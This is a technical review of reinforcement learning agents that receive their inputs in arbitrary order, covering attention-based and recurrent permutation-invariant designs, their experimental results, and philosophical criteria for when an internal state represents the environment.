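# Interpreting what reinforcement learning agents learn about their environment when the order of their inputs is arbitrary

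## Reinforcement learning agents and observations in arbitrary order

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers, and responds with an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The state is the full condition of the environment at that moment, and an observation may include all or only part of it. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end point such as a time limit.

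The environment's dynamics are separate from the agent's behavior. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) writes these dynamics as p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t), the probability of the next state and the reward given the current state and action. The agent cannot access this rule directly and receives only observations and rewards. When a single observation leaves out part of the state, a good policy often has to depend on the whole history. A recurrent network handles this by carrying internal values from one step to the next. Many agents also compute a latent code, a vector of internal values derived from the observations, and pass it to the later layers that select the action.

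The running example is cart-pole swing-up. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to swing the pole up and keep it there. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) uses a version in which the action is one number and the observation has five components, or channels: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. The reward is higher the closer the cart is to the centre and the closer the cosine is to 1, its value when the pole is upright. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps.

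Suppose the cart is 0.4 to the right of the centre and moving left at 1.2, with the pole 60 degrees from upright and turning at 2.0. The observation is then (0.4, −1.2, 0.5, 0.87, 2.0). The agent could also receive these values in another order, such as (0.87, 2.0, 0.4, 0.5, −1.2). The cart and pole are in the same state, but the third number is now the cart's position instead of the cosine of the pole's angle. A channel's role is the quantity it carries, and a shuffle reorders the channels without changing their values. Five channels have 120 possible orders.

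### Invariance and equivariance

Two properties describe how shuffling a function's inputs can affect its output. Here x is the list of inputs, and x[s] is the same list in the order s. A function f is permutation-invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every x and every s. The sum is permutation-invariant, so (2, 5, 8) and (8, 2, 5) both give 15. "First number minus last number" is not, since it gives −6 for the first list and 3 for the second.

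A function h is permutation-equivariant if h(x[s]) = h(x)[s] for every permutation s, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Subtracting the average from each entry of a list has this property. The list (2, 5, 8) becomes (−3, 0, 3), and the reordered list (8, 2, 5) becomes (3, −3, 0), which contains the same values in the new order.

A function that always returns 7 is perfectly invariant to the order of its inputs but ignores them, which is why Tang and Ha ask for a "non-trivial" function. Trained policies can have a similar problem. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained teams of simulated agents to spread out over landmarks, and penalized policies whose outputs failed to follow a reordering of the team. With three agents, the penalty cut the share of actions that changed under a random reordering from 0.498 to 0.196, but raised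 the share of time steps in which all three agents chose the same action from 0.187 to 0.739. With four agents, no actions changed under reordering, and all the agents chose the same action at every step. The four-agent results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that the task score may not expose such a policy, since the two of the six variants that collapsed in this way had the best and the worst return.

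### Four kinds of shuffling

Experiments differ in when the input order changes, and a result for one kind of change does not carry over to another. In the mildest case, the experimenter connects the sensors in an unknown order before training, and that order stays fixed during and after training. An ordinary network performs just as well under this arrangement, for reasons the worked example below explains.

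An ordinary network performs much worse when the order changes every episode. Tang and Ha trained a two-layer network on the five cart-pole channels in their usual order, then tested it with the channels shuffled. Its average score over 1000 episodes fell from 593 to 38. Their own agent, whose first layer (AttentionNeuron) combines the channels without regard to order, scored 472 unshuffled and 471 shuffled. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, found the same pattern on an easier four-channel task, in which the agent only has to keep a pole balanced. With a new random order each episode, a standard recurrent network averaged 172.8, against 485.2 for their permutation-invariant model. The recurrent network's scores had a standard deviation of 210, larger than their mean, presumably because the network can still balance the pole under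 a few of the 24 possible orders.

A reshuffle changes the order of the inputs in the middle of an episode, so the memory an agent has built up for one channel is then applied to a different quantity. The average score of Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent fell from 471 to 242 with a reshuffle every 100 steps, and to 107 with one every 25. These drops are consistent with the definition of invariance, which covers only a shuffle that stays fixed for the whole episode. An agent with a separate memory for each channel gives the same outputs under a fixed shuffle because each memory moves with its channel. After a mid-episode reshuffle, each memory receives input from a different channel, and the outputs can change. Pedersen and Risi's model nevertheless averaged 481.8 on its balancing task with a reshuffle every five steps. The two agents and the two tasks differ in several ways, and the scores alone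 are not enough to determine which difference matters.

In the last case, the actions are shuffled along with the observations, so the agent must also learn what each action does. Tang and Ha's agent cannot do this, and they argue that it would need feedback from the environment, including reward. Kirsch and colleagues' agent gets such feedback by taking its previous action and reward as inputs, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next. After training on the usual order in cart-pole and two other control tasks, it performed equally well when the observations and actions were shuffled, while a standard recurrent learner failed.

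Performance depends heavily on how often the order of the actions changes. Pedersen and Risi extended their model to shuffled outputs and found that it performed well when the order of inputs and outputs stayed fixed for a whole episode, but increasingly badly as reshuffles became more frequent. They point out that the first action after each reshuffle of the outputs is random. With two opposite actions, a single try is enough to learn which is which. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a test environment with six buttons whose numbering changes every episode, with 720 possible orders. Agents that make no provision for this fail. In *Breaking the Grid* (2026), two methods that had learned to solve a maze both failed once the actuators were in a different order.

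### Why a fixed order is harmless to one network and not to another

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input, and each connection has its own weight. For example, a layer with three inputs and two units could have a weight matrix W with rows (1, 3, 0) and (0, −1, 2). For the input (2, 5, 8), the first unit computes 1·2 + 3·5 + 0·8 = 17 and the second computes 0·2 − 1·5 + 2·8 = 11.

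Now suppose the sensor readings arrive as (8, 2, 5), and we reorder the columns of W in the same way. The rows become (0, 1, 3) and (2, 0, −1). The first unit computes 0·8 + 1·2 + 3·5 = 17 and the second computes 2·8 + 0·2 − 1·5 = 11. All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the network computes the same function of the physical quantities. In matrix notation, if P is the matrix that shuffles the inputs, then (WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx.

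The example shows that suitable weights exist for any order, but not that training would find them. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that training is equally likely to find them whatever the order, provided the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution. If one copy of a network trains on the original data and another trains on shuffled data, starting from weights shuffled to match, every update preserves the match between their weights, so the two always make the same predictions. Because the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, the shuffled starting point is exactly as likely as the unshuffled one. The argument covers common training methods such as Adam. It concerns learning from a fixed set of labelled data, but it extends to reinforcement learning because two agents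 that choose the same actions also collect the same experience. Kirsch and colleagues give a similar argument for agents that learn by backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight updates, and also cover shuffled outputs.

A convolutional network, by contrast, depends on the order of its inputs because it slides one small set of weights along them and combines only neighbours. For example, a filter that computes "right neighbour minus left neighbour" gives (3, 3) on (2, 5, 8). On (8, 2, 5) it gives (−6, 3), and no choice of the two filter weights can restore the difference between 8 and 5, because they are no longer neighbours. The loss is severe in images, where edges and shapes are relations between adjacent pixels. Relying on order can also let a network learn from fewer examples. Li and colleagues construct a classification task that a convolutional network can learn from a constant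 number of examples, while a fully connected network under standard gradient training needs a number that grows with the square of the input's dimension.

The order of its inputs affects a fully connected network only after training. If the original W receives (8, 2, 5) with its columns unchanged, the two units give 14 and 8 instead of 17 and 11. Each column's position determines which channel it multiplies, so after a change of order the column suited to the cosine multiplies something else. A network could be trained on shuffled inputs from the outset, and Tang and Ha grant that a large enough one might then memorise the patterns. Pedersen and Risi doubt that this scales, because a network cannot meaningfully interpolate between two orders. Five channels can be ordered in 120 ways, and the 28 channels of the simulated four-legged "ant" that Tang and Ha also tested can be ordered in about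 3 × 10²⁹.

### Anonymous channels and self-describing items

Much of the literature on permutation-invariant agents deals with an easier problem than the shuffled cart-pole. Suppose an agent receives a list of three objects. Shuffling the list loses no information if each object comes with its type and coordinates. The policies that *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews under the heading of permutation awareness treat observations as sets of such entities. *SPECTra* (2025), which presents a method for training teams of agents, states that an invariant architecture is not enough and that the observations must also split into entities in the right way.

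Each cart-pole channel provides a single number. A reading of 0.5 could be a position, a cosine or a velocity, and usually only its place in the list distinguishes them. Shuffling the channels into an unknown order therefore removes information from a single observation, whereas shuffling self-describing items only relabels them. Some of that information can be recovered over time, because the velocity channel tracks the rate at which the position channel changes, and the squares of the sine and cosine always add up to 1. Working out the channels' roles from such clues is called identification. Patches of a shuffled video game screen are an intermediate case, since a patch that shows a paddle contains a good deal of identifying information, while a patch of plain background contains almost none.

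Success with self-describing items is thus no evidence of identification, since there was nothing to identify.

### From sensory substitution to a question about agents

Sensory substitution, the use of one sense to supply information that normally comes through another, motivated Tang and Ha's work. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his collaborators presented the best-known early system in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). According to Eagleman and Perrotta's *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023), a blind volunteer sat in a converted dental chair while a grid of 400 tips pressed the image from a video camera onto the volunteer's back. Over days of training, the volunteers learned to tell lines and simple objects apart, and they did better when they could point the camera themselves. The counterpart to that control in Tang and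 Ha's agent is that each channel's module receives the agent's previous action along with its own reading.

Machine versions of the problem predate the current agents. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a learning program control of a robot without specifying what the sensors measured or what the motors did. Their methods relied on general regularities, such as the mostly smooth effect of motor signals on sensor readings, and produced an explicit model of the robot and its surroundings that a person could inspect. A permutation-invariant network produces no such model. Ha and Tang (2021), in *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, write that each module in their network has to "figure out the meaning and context of its input signal", but they directly observed mostly scores.

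A recent experiment on people shows why scores alone may not reveal what a learner has learned. Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, taught 60 sighted adults to recognise simple images from sounds. One group heard height as pitch and horizontal position as time, a second group had the two swapped, and a third heard an arbitrary tone for each image. After less than half an hour of learning, all three groups recognised familiar images more often than chance, but only the two groups with a systematic code also recognised new images more often than chance. Success on the familiar images could come from understanding the code or from memorising pairs, and testing people on new images helped distinguish the two.

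The first question about an agent whose observations are shuffled is whether it distinguishes channel roles, meaning that something inside it comes to differ according to which quantity a channel carries, and that its actions depend on this difference. The second is whether it has learned the dynamics well enough to predict what the cart and pole will do next. An agent could distinguish the roles while knowing little about the dynamics, since a rule such as "push towards the side on which the pole leans" requires the right channel but no forecast. The two kinds of knowledge still overlap, because an agent that identifies the velocity channel by its relation to the position channel is already using part of the dynamics. Shuffling doesn't change the dynamics, so a steady score under shuffling is only indirect evidence about whether the agent has learned them. It remains to establish which kinds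 of evidence (scores, patterns of choice, internal values, the effects of altering those values, internal predictions) would be different if the agent lacked the knowledge in question.

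## How an agent can be built to ignore input order

Part of an agent's robustness to shuffled inputs comes from the arithmetic of its first layer, so it exists before any training. Separating this part from what the agent has learned requires understanding how the layer works. The main example is AttentionNeuron, the layer that Tang and Ha put in front of an otherwise ordinary policy network.

### The AttentionNeuron layer

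The layer takes in the current observation o_t, whose N channels may come in any order, and the agent's previous action a_{t−1}. It runs a copy of one small network, f_k, on each channel, and all the copies have the same weights. The copy for channel i receives that channel's reading, o_t[i], together with the previous action, and outputs a short vector, the key. A second shared function, f_v, turns each reading into a value, which is what the channel contributes to the output. Stacking the keys and values as rows gives two matrices:

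K(o_t, a_{t−1}) = [ f_k(o_t[1], a_{t−1}) ; … ; f_k(o_t[N], a_{t−1}) ],  V(o_t) = [ f_v(o_t[1]) ; … ; f_v(o_t[N]) ]

The layer also holds a matrix Q of M queries, which are fixed vectors that do not depend on the observation. It takes the dot product of every query with every key, passes each result through a function σ to get a weight, and adds up the values using these weights. The result is the latent code m_t:

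m_t = σ( [Q W_q] [K(o_t, a_{t−1}) W_k]ᵀ / √d_q ) [V(o_t) W_v]

The matrices W_q, W_k and W_v resize the queries, keys and values. Dividing by √d_q, where d_q is the length of a resized query, stops the dot products from growing with that length. The latent code has one row per query, so its size doesn't depend on the number of channels.

The fixed queries come from the Set Transformer, an earlier network for unordered sets. In ordinary self-attention, the queries are also computed from the inputs, so the output has one row per input, and reordering the inputs reorders the rows in the same way. This property is called equivariance. Fixing the queries makes the output invariant to input order instead. Tang and Ha set the queries with the sine and cosine codes that Transformers use to mark word positions, because they found that this encourages more distinct outputs than training the queries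 directly. These codes number the rows of the output rather than the input channels, so the output still doesn't depend on input order.

### Why the order drops out

In a small example, three channels have values 2, 5 and 8, and f_k gives them the keys 1, 3 and −1. The two queries are 1 and −2. To keep the arithmetic simple, every vector has one entry, the W matrices equal 1, and σ replaces negative numbers with 0.

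The first query's products with the keys are 1, 3 and −1, so the weights are 1, 3 and 0, and the output is 1·2 + 3·5 + 0·8 = 17. The second query's products are −2, −6 and 2, so the weights are 0, 0 and 2, and the output is 0·2 + 0·5 + 2·8 = 16. The latent code is (17, 16).

Now the same channels arrive in the order (8, 2, 5). Each key depends on the channel's reading, not its place in the list, so the keys are now −1, 1 and 3. The first query gives 0·8 + 1·2 + 3·5 = 17 and the second gives 2·8 + 0·2 + 0·5 = 16, so the latent code is still (17, 16).

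The general proof has the same form. Writing q_j and k_i for the resized queries and keys, and v_i for the resized values, row j of the latent code is

m_t[j] = Σ_i σ(q_j · k_i / √d_q) v_i

and a shuffle changes only the order in which the terms are added. The image versions of the agent use softmax for σ, which divides each weight by a total over all channels. That total is also a sum, so the proof still holds.

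The proof also covers an f_k with a memory, as long as the order stays fixed for the whole episode. All the memories start with the same contents, and each one moves with its channel when the inputs are shuffled. The shuffled and unshuffled agents therefore take the same first action, reach the same next state and match at every later step.

A fixed shuffle of the inputs has no effect on an AttentionNeuron agent, whether its weights are random or trained. Training on shuffled episodes would therefore teach it nothing extra, since for this agent they are equivalent to the unshuffled ones. *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) directly tests this kind of guarantee on a policy that controls a fluid flow using readings from several probes. When the probes were shuffled, the order-independent policy gave exactly the same results as before, while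 an ordinary network gave the maximum control output throughout.

An ordinary network trained to ignore input order does so only approximately. Thakur and Singhal add the penalty ‖P⁻¹f(PX) − f(X)‖² to the training loss, where P shuffles the agents in a team and P⁻¹ restores their order. About 11% of actions still changed under a random reordering, even with the heavier of the two penalties they tried on three-agent teams.

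### What lets the layer distinguish channels

Invariance on its own discards the information about what each input channel measures. Suppose the cart is 0.4 to the right of the centre and moving left at 1.2. In another state, with the pole unchanged, the cart is 1.2 to the left and moving right at 0.4. Both states give the same five numbers in a different order, so a permutation-invariant agent with no memory and no other input must choose the same action in both, even though the cart is on opposite sides of the track.

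The cart-pole and Ant agents avoid this because f_k is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Each channel has its own copy of the LSTM with its own memory, so two channels that both read 0.4 can have different keys if their earlier readings differed.

Tang and Ha argue that memory may not be enough to tell the sensors apart, because most readings on a legged robot are joint angles and velocities that stay within the same bounds and change in similar patterns. The previous action lets each copy of f_k relate changes in its reading to what the agent has just done. This works because the actions always arrive in a fixed order. The third of the Ant's eight action numbers always drives the same joint, so f_k can learn weights specific to that joint, though not to any one sensor.

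In the cart-pole agent, the equations simplify enough to show exactly how the channels interact. Here f_v passes the reading through unchanged, W_v does nothing, and σ is the tanh function applied to each product separately. A single linear layer with weights c_j and a constant b turns the latent code into the action. Substituting one equation into the other gives

action = b + Σ_i g_i o_t[i],  where g_i = Σ_j c_j tanh(q_j · k_i / √d_q)

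The agent multiplies each reading by a gain and adds up the results. The gain on a channel depends only on that channel's readings so far and on the agent's past actions.

No part of this agent compares two channels directly. It cannot identify a channel from its relation to another, such as velocity's relation to position, except through any effect the other channels had on past actions. A gain that settles at a suitable value for the pole's angular velocity would show that the agent is sensitive to that channel's role, but the formula does not require the agent to predict the next state.

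### From single readings to patches of a screen

Tang and Ha built four versions of the agent, for cart-pole, Ant, the Atari table-tennis game Pong, and CarRacing, in which the agent steers a car around a track viewed from above.

| | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 5 readings | 28 readings | 196 patches | 256 patches |
| Action numbers given to f_k | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
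| History available to each key | LSTM memory | LSTM memory | 4 stacked frames | 4 stacked frames |
| σ | tanh | tanh | softmax | softmax |
| Size of latent code | 16 | 32 | 400 × 32 | 1024 × 16 |
| Next stage | linear layer | fully connected layer | convolutional network | attention and recurrent controller |
| Training | evolution | evolution or cloning | cloning | evolution |

For the two games, Tang and Ha convert the screen to greyscale, stack four consecutive frames and cut the stack into patches of 6 by 6 pixels. Each patch is one channel, with 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 numbers. The agent computes the channel's value from these numbers, and its key from the differences between consecutive frames (108 numbers) with the previous action appended. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels also worked to some extent, but single pixels did not.

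Neither the key nor the value includes the patch's position on the screen. All patches in which nothing has changed over the four frames have the same key, since their differences are all zero. If a ball on a plain background appears six pixels lower in all four frames, the layer receives the same collection of patches and returns the same latent code. The Pong agent must therefore respond to the ball using other clues, such as the ball's location within its patch, its motion and the agent's last action.

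Because the Pong agent has no recurrent memory, a reshuffle should disturb it only while its stack contains frames from both before and after the change. But its score falls steeply when reshuffles are frequent, so those few steps would have to hurt its play a great deal.

Tang and Ha arrange Pong's 400 output rows in a 20 by 20 grid and pass the grid to a convolutional network, which worked better than a fully connected one. Each cell corresponds to a query, not to a place on the screen, so any useful relation between neighbouring cells has to come from training.

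The CarRacing agent arranges its output in a 32 by 32 grid. A second attention stage, taken from an earlier agent called AttentionAgent, selects ten cells for a recurrent controller, so the agent's memory comes after the channels have been combined. At first, the car jittered from side to side even on straight road. Tang and Ha suspected that the frame differences were responsible, because constant steering changes the picture and so provides more information for the keys. They fixed the jitter by replacing each latent code with a weighted average of itself and the previous one. A small network computes the weight from the controller's memory and the last action.

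### How Tang and Ha trained the agents

The cart-pole, Ant and CarRacing agents learned through evolution strategies, which need no gradients. In each generation, the algorithm drew 256 candidate sets of weights, ran each for 16 episodes, and shifted the next generation towards those with the highest total reward. Training the cart-pole agent took 14,000 generations, or about 57 million episodes. Training did not include frequent reshuffling of the inputs.

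The Pong agent learned by behaviour cloning, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. The teacher was an ordinary Pong agent trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Tang and Ha recorded 1,000 runs of the teacher and trained the permutation-invariant student to match the scores the teacher gave each action. The student never learned from reward, so what it encodes about the game is what helped it copy the teacher's choices, which may not include everything the teacher had learned.

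Tang and Ha also cloned an ordinary Ant agent. A student with the same architecture as the evolved Ant agent performed worse and less consistently, while a larger student matched it. They suggest that the small invariant network was not expressive enough to copy a teacher without that constraint.

### Simpler designs with the same property

An agent does not need attention to ignore input order. Pedersen and Risi reduce the requirements to two conditions. To be independent of input order, a network must have no trained parameter tied to a particular place in the input. To be independent of input size, it must combine the inputs into a representation that does not grow with their number.

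AttentionNeuron meets both conditions, but it adds up the channels, so when Tang and Ha doubled the number of cart-pole inputs, they had to halve the layer's output to compensate. In Pedersen and Risi's model, each reading goes into its own recurrent "input unit", and all the input units share one set of weights. The model averages the units' outputs instead of adding them up, and passes the result to another recurrent unit, the integrator. Two ordinary layers then choose the action, and the integrator's output also goes back to the input units.

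Pedersen and Risi removed parts of this model to find out which ones mattered. Removing the feedback made little difference on their three tasks and cut the number of trained parameters from 24,064 to 5,584. Removing the memory from the input units made training much harder, and most runs found no solution within 5,000 generations. But the best network with no memory anywhere averaged about 496 out of a possible 500 on the pole-balancing task.

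This result is important because a permutation-invariant network without memory can respond only to the collection of numbers it receives at that moment, so it cannot use past inputs to work out which channel is which. A plausible explanation is that, near balance, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all require a push in the same direction when they are positive. A rule that treats the four readings alike could then work well. Such a rule is less likely to work for swing-up, where the pole starts in many positions.

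Reshuffling also cannot affect the memoryless network, because it has no memory that could be misapplied. Its balancing score stayed between 494 and 498 at every reshuffling rate. The full model has no such guarantee, but its scores also changed little. With a reshuffle every five steps, it averaged −104.5 on Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing up to a given height, compared with −108.9 with a fixed order. On Mountain Car, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, its average fell from −99.5 to −107.5.

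Pedersen and Risi also plotted the memories of the four input units. In an episode without reshuffling, each unit kept a distinct pattern throughout. The patterns changed soon after each reshuffle, which they describe as the units switching roles. The plots fit that description, but a recurrent unit's memory will usually change when its input changes, whether or not it encodes a role.

Replacing the final layers with one recurrent "output unit" per action makes the model independent of the order of its actions as well as its inputs. These units share their weights and receive identical messages from the integrator, so only differences in their memories can make them behave differently. Small random starting values provide the initial difference.

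### Successors to AttentionNeuron

Later work on the same design has mostly aimed at faster learning. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keys K with K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K| and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. On Tang and Ha's four tasks, this cut training time in days by a factor of about three to eight. Cart-pole needed 5,000 iterations instead of 14,000, and Pong needed 9,000 instead of 90,000. After 5,000 iterations on cart-pole, the new agent scored 512 on average, compared with 265 for the original.

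Muzaffar and colleagues state that their layer remains permutation-invariant, but their parameter counts cast doubt on this. The cart-pole agent grows from 913 parameters to 998, and the Ant agent from 2,504 to 3,428. These increases of 85 and 924 exactly match the parameter counts of fully connected layers from 16 queries to 5 channels (16 × 5 + 5) and from 32 queries to 28 channels (32 × 28 + 28). Such a layer would make the matrix shapes in the formula compatible, but it would also give every input position its own weights, which violates Pedersen and Risi's first condition. Comparing scores on shuffled and unshuffled inputs would help settle this, but the published results do not include that comparison.

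*Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (Adeel and Bilal, 2026) does make that comparison for a related architecture called Co4. Its design draws on brain cells that combine sensory evidence with context, and it uses queries, keys and values to adjust one another. Adeel and Bilal worked from Tang and Ha's code and found that Co4 learned faster than the original on cart-pole and several other control tasks.

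After 1,000 episodes of cart-pole training, Co4 scored 428 with the inputs in order and 267 with them shuffled. After 10,000 episodes, the scores were 538 and 536. The original layer's two scores never differed by more than one point. An exactly invariant layer ignores input order even before training, so the early gap suggests that Co4's later insensitivity to order came partly from training, unless the gap was due to chance in the test episodes.

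Adeel and Bilal also added two channels of pure noise and plotted the attention weights after 100 training episodes. The original layer gave the noise substantial weight, while Co4 gave it almost none. This shows that Co4 can separate useful channels from useless ones to some extent, but not that it can distinguish one useful channel from another.

### Encoders for sets of objects

Many of the order-independent agents of 2026 receive lists of objects rather than anonymous readings. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ORBiT. It receives each object's type, along with its position and velocity relative to a chosen "anchor" object, usually the player. A shared layer encodes each object, and a transformer without position codes passes information between the encodings. The agent then chooses its action from a single vector,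 the average of the transformer's outputs over all the objects.

The experiments separate the effect of ignoring order from the effect of relative coordinates. On 13 Atari games, scored so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level, ORBiT reached 1.10, compared with 0.54 for the same transformer with absolute coordinates. Shuffling the objects had essentially no effect on either transformer, while ordinary networks lost 85% to 93% of their performance with either kind of coordinates. Shifting the whole scene halved the performance of the transformer with absolute coordinates but reduced ORBiT's by about 1%.

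An agent that ignores input order can still play badly. In a game of tag, ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode and the absolute-coordinate transformer made 1.8, although both ignore order to the same degree. ORBiT's catches fell to 0.7 per episode when Derstroff and colleagues made an irrelevant moving object the anchor.

The problem of memory returns when an agent has to follow objects over time. Some image encoders divide a picture into "slots", one for each object, but the same object may end up in a different slot in the next frame. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to start each frame's slots from the previous frame's so that an object tends to keep its slot.

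Another option is to combine the objects afresh in every frame. *S2M-Trek* (2026) tests this approach on a wheel-legged robot that carries several balls, with the balls' slots relabelled at every frame. In the hardest setting, the robot met the strict success criterion in 39% to 41% of trials. In two training runs with a different encoder, it met the criterion in 22% and 23% of trials with relabelling, and in 70% and 79% without it. The second encoder evidently benefited a good deal from stable slots.

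*OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each object an explicit identity, in the form of an address assigned at the start of an episode. The robot policy learns from demonstrations, not from reward. Each address combines a description of the object, its initial appearance and a code drawn independently of slot order. The attention keys for objects depend on this address and the frame's place in the sequence, while the values carry the object's current state. In AttentionNeuron, the keys come from the changing readings.

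This policy succeeded in 89.3% of trials when the camera, layout or robot's starting position was changed, compared with 78.6% for a policy that used the same object slots with standard attention. A separate vision system finds and tracks the objects and supplies their addresses, so the policy does not have to identify the objects itself, but it depends on the addresses being correct. When Liu and colleagues swapped the initial addresses of two objects, success in scenes with a distractor of the same class fell from 80.0% to 54.3%.

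## When an internal state stands for a quantity in the environment

The object addresses in OA-WAM have a known meaning, but the shuffled cart-pole provides nothing similar. If an agent does well there, saying that it "has learned what its inputs mean" could mean only that it acts well in any channel order, or that it distinguishes the channels' roles, or even that it can predict how the cart and pole will move.

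In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state of a network, such as a latent code, whatever it contains. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this use is too loose to be theoretically useful. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that help explain how a system behaves. Their conditions for calling a state a representation can turn a vague claim about an agent into several testable ones.

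### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input s into a vector of internal values h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into the output. Harding proposes three criteria for judging whether h(s) represents a property Z of the inputs. h(s) must carry information about Z, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for h(s) to misrepresent Z. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

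"Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a random shuffle puts one of the five cart-pole channels first in the list. The uncertainty about that channel's role is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the agent's memory for the channel shows only whether the channel carries a velocity (the cart's or the pole's), the remaining uncertainty is 3/5 · log₂ 3 + 2/5 · log₂ 2 = 1.35 bits, so the memory carries 0.97 bits about the role.

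Under this definition, if an ordinary network always receives its channels in the same order, H(Z) is zero and no internal state can carry information about which channel has which role. Even so, the network treats the channels differently because of its weights. Harding makes the related point that mutual information is carried by the pattern of internal values across many inputs, not by a single vector of them.

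To test for information, Harding trains a probe, a small model that predicts Z from h(s), and checks it on inputs not used in training. A successful probe guarantees that the mutual information between h(s) and Z is above some minimum. But this test is easy to pass. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which do the same for temperature. The raw cart-pole observation carries information about the pole's angle, and so do most functions of it, including the latent code of many untrained networks.

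The use criterion is harder to meet. Harding puts it as a counterfactual: if an intervention reduces the information that h(s) carries about Z and leaves h(s) otherwise unchanged, the output should get worse. One difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part reads the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention a to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part:

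H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

Plausible probes might be linear, for example, and no larger than necessary. Another difficulty is that the same internal values can carry information about several properties. An intervention that erases the pole's angle may also damage information about its angular velocity, which would lower the score even if the agent didn't use the angle.

In Harding's hypothetical example of misrepresentation, a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, an internal state is in error when the downstream part of the model, using that state in its usual way, processes the input as if the input had a property it lacks.

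### The dispute over misrepresentation

Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike some other accounts, this one does not include the possibility of error among its conditions.

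Yetman argues that correct and incorrect representations do not by themselves explain success and failure, because how a representation is used matters as much as its accuracy. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that has only the highways right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for when a language model has beliefs, also finds a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

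The philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a sense that rules out falsehood, so a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that a theory equating representing with carrying information in this sense would leave no room for misrepresentation. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is an average over many cases, so it can be high even if the state is sometimes wrong.

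Yetman's examples show that error explains little without an account of how the system uses the state. Error can still serve as a test, and shuffled agents are a good place to apply it. Suppose a reshuffle sends the pole's angular velocity to the copy of the network that has been receiving the cart's position. If the agent's memory stood for "this is the position channel", the agent should, for a while, push as if the angular velocity were the cart's position. An experimenter can calculate that push in advance. A network that the reshuffle had merely disrupted would not be expected to err in that particular direction.

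### A fourth criterion for dynamics

An internal state could meet all three of Harding's criteria for the pole's angle without the agent having learned anything about how the pole moves. Knowledge of the dynamics requires a further criterion: the internal states must change as the environment does. Let T be the transition rule, so that the state x and the action a lead to the next state T(x, a), and let φ(x) be the agent's internal code for x. The agent then needs an internal rule F for which

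φ(T(x, a)) = F(φ(x), a)

Encoding the next state must give the same result as applying the internal rule to the current state's code. *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) uses the mathematical term "homomorphism" for this match between an action's effect in the world and its effect in the code.

The code doesn't have to copy the environment's numbers. Suppose the cart is at 0.4 and moving at −1.2, and one time step lasts 0.1 seconds. If we ignore any push, the cart will next be at 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. An agent that stores both quantities at double size has the code (0.8, −2.4). The rule "add a tenth of the second number to the first" gives 0.56, which is the correct code for 0.28.

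The rule F must produce the next code without using the next observation. Otherwise, any internal state that copies the input would meet the criterion, because it changes whenever the input does. *Homomorphism Autoencoder* also assumes that actions form a group, which means, among other things, that every action has another that undoes it. This assumption fits a camera that can pan left and then right, but not a cart with a falling pole, because moving the cart back doesn't undo the fall. The equation doesn't depend on this assumption.

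### A thermostat and a cart-pole agent

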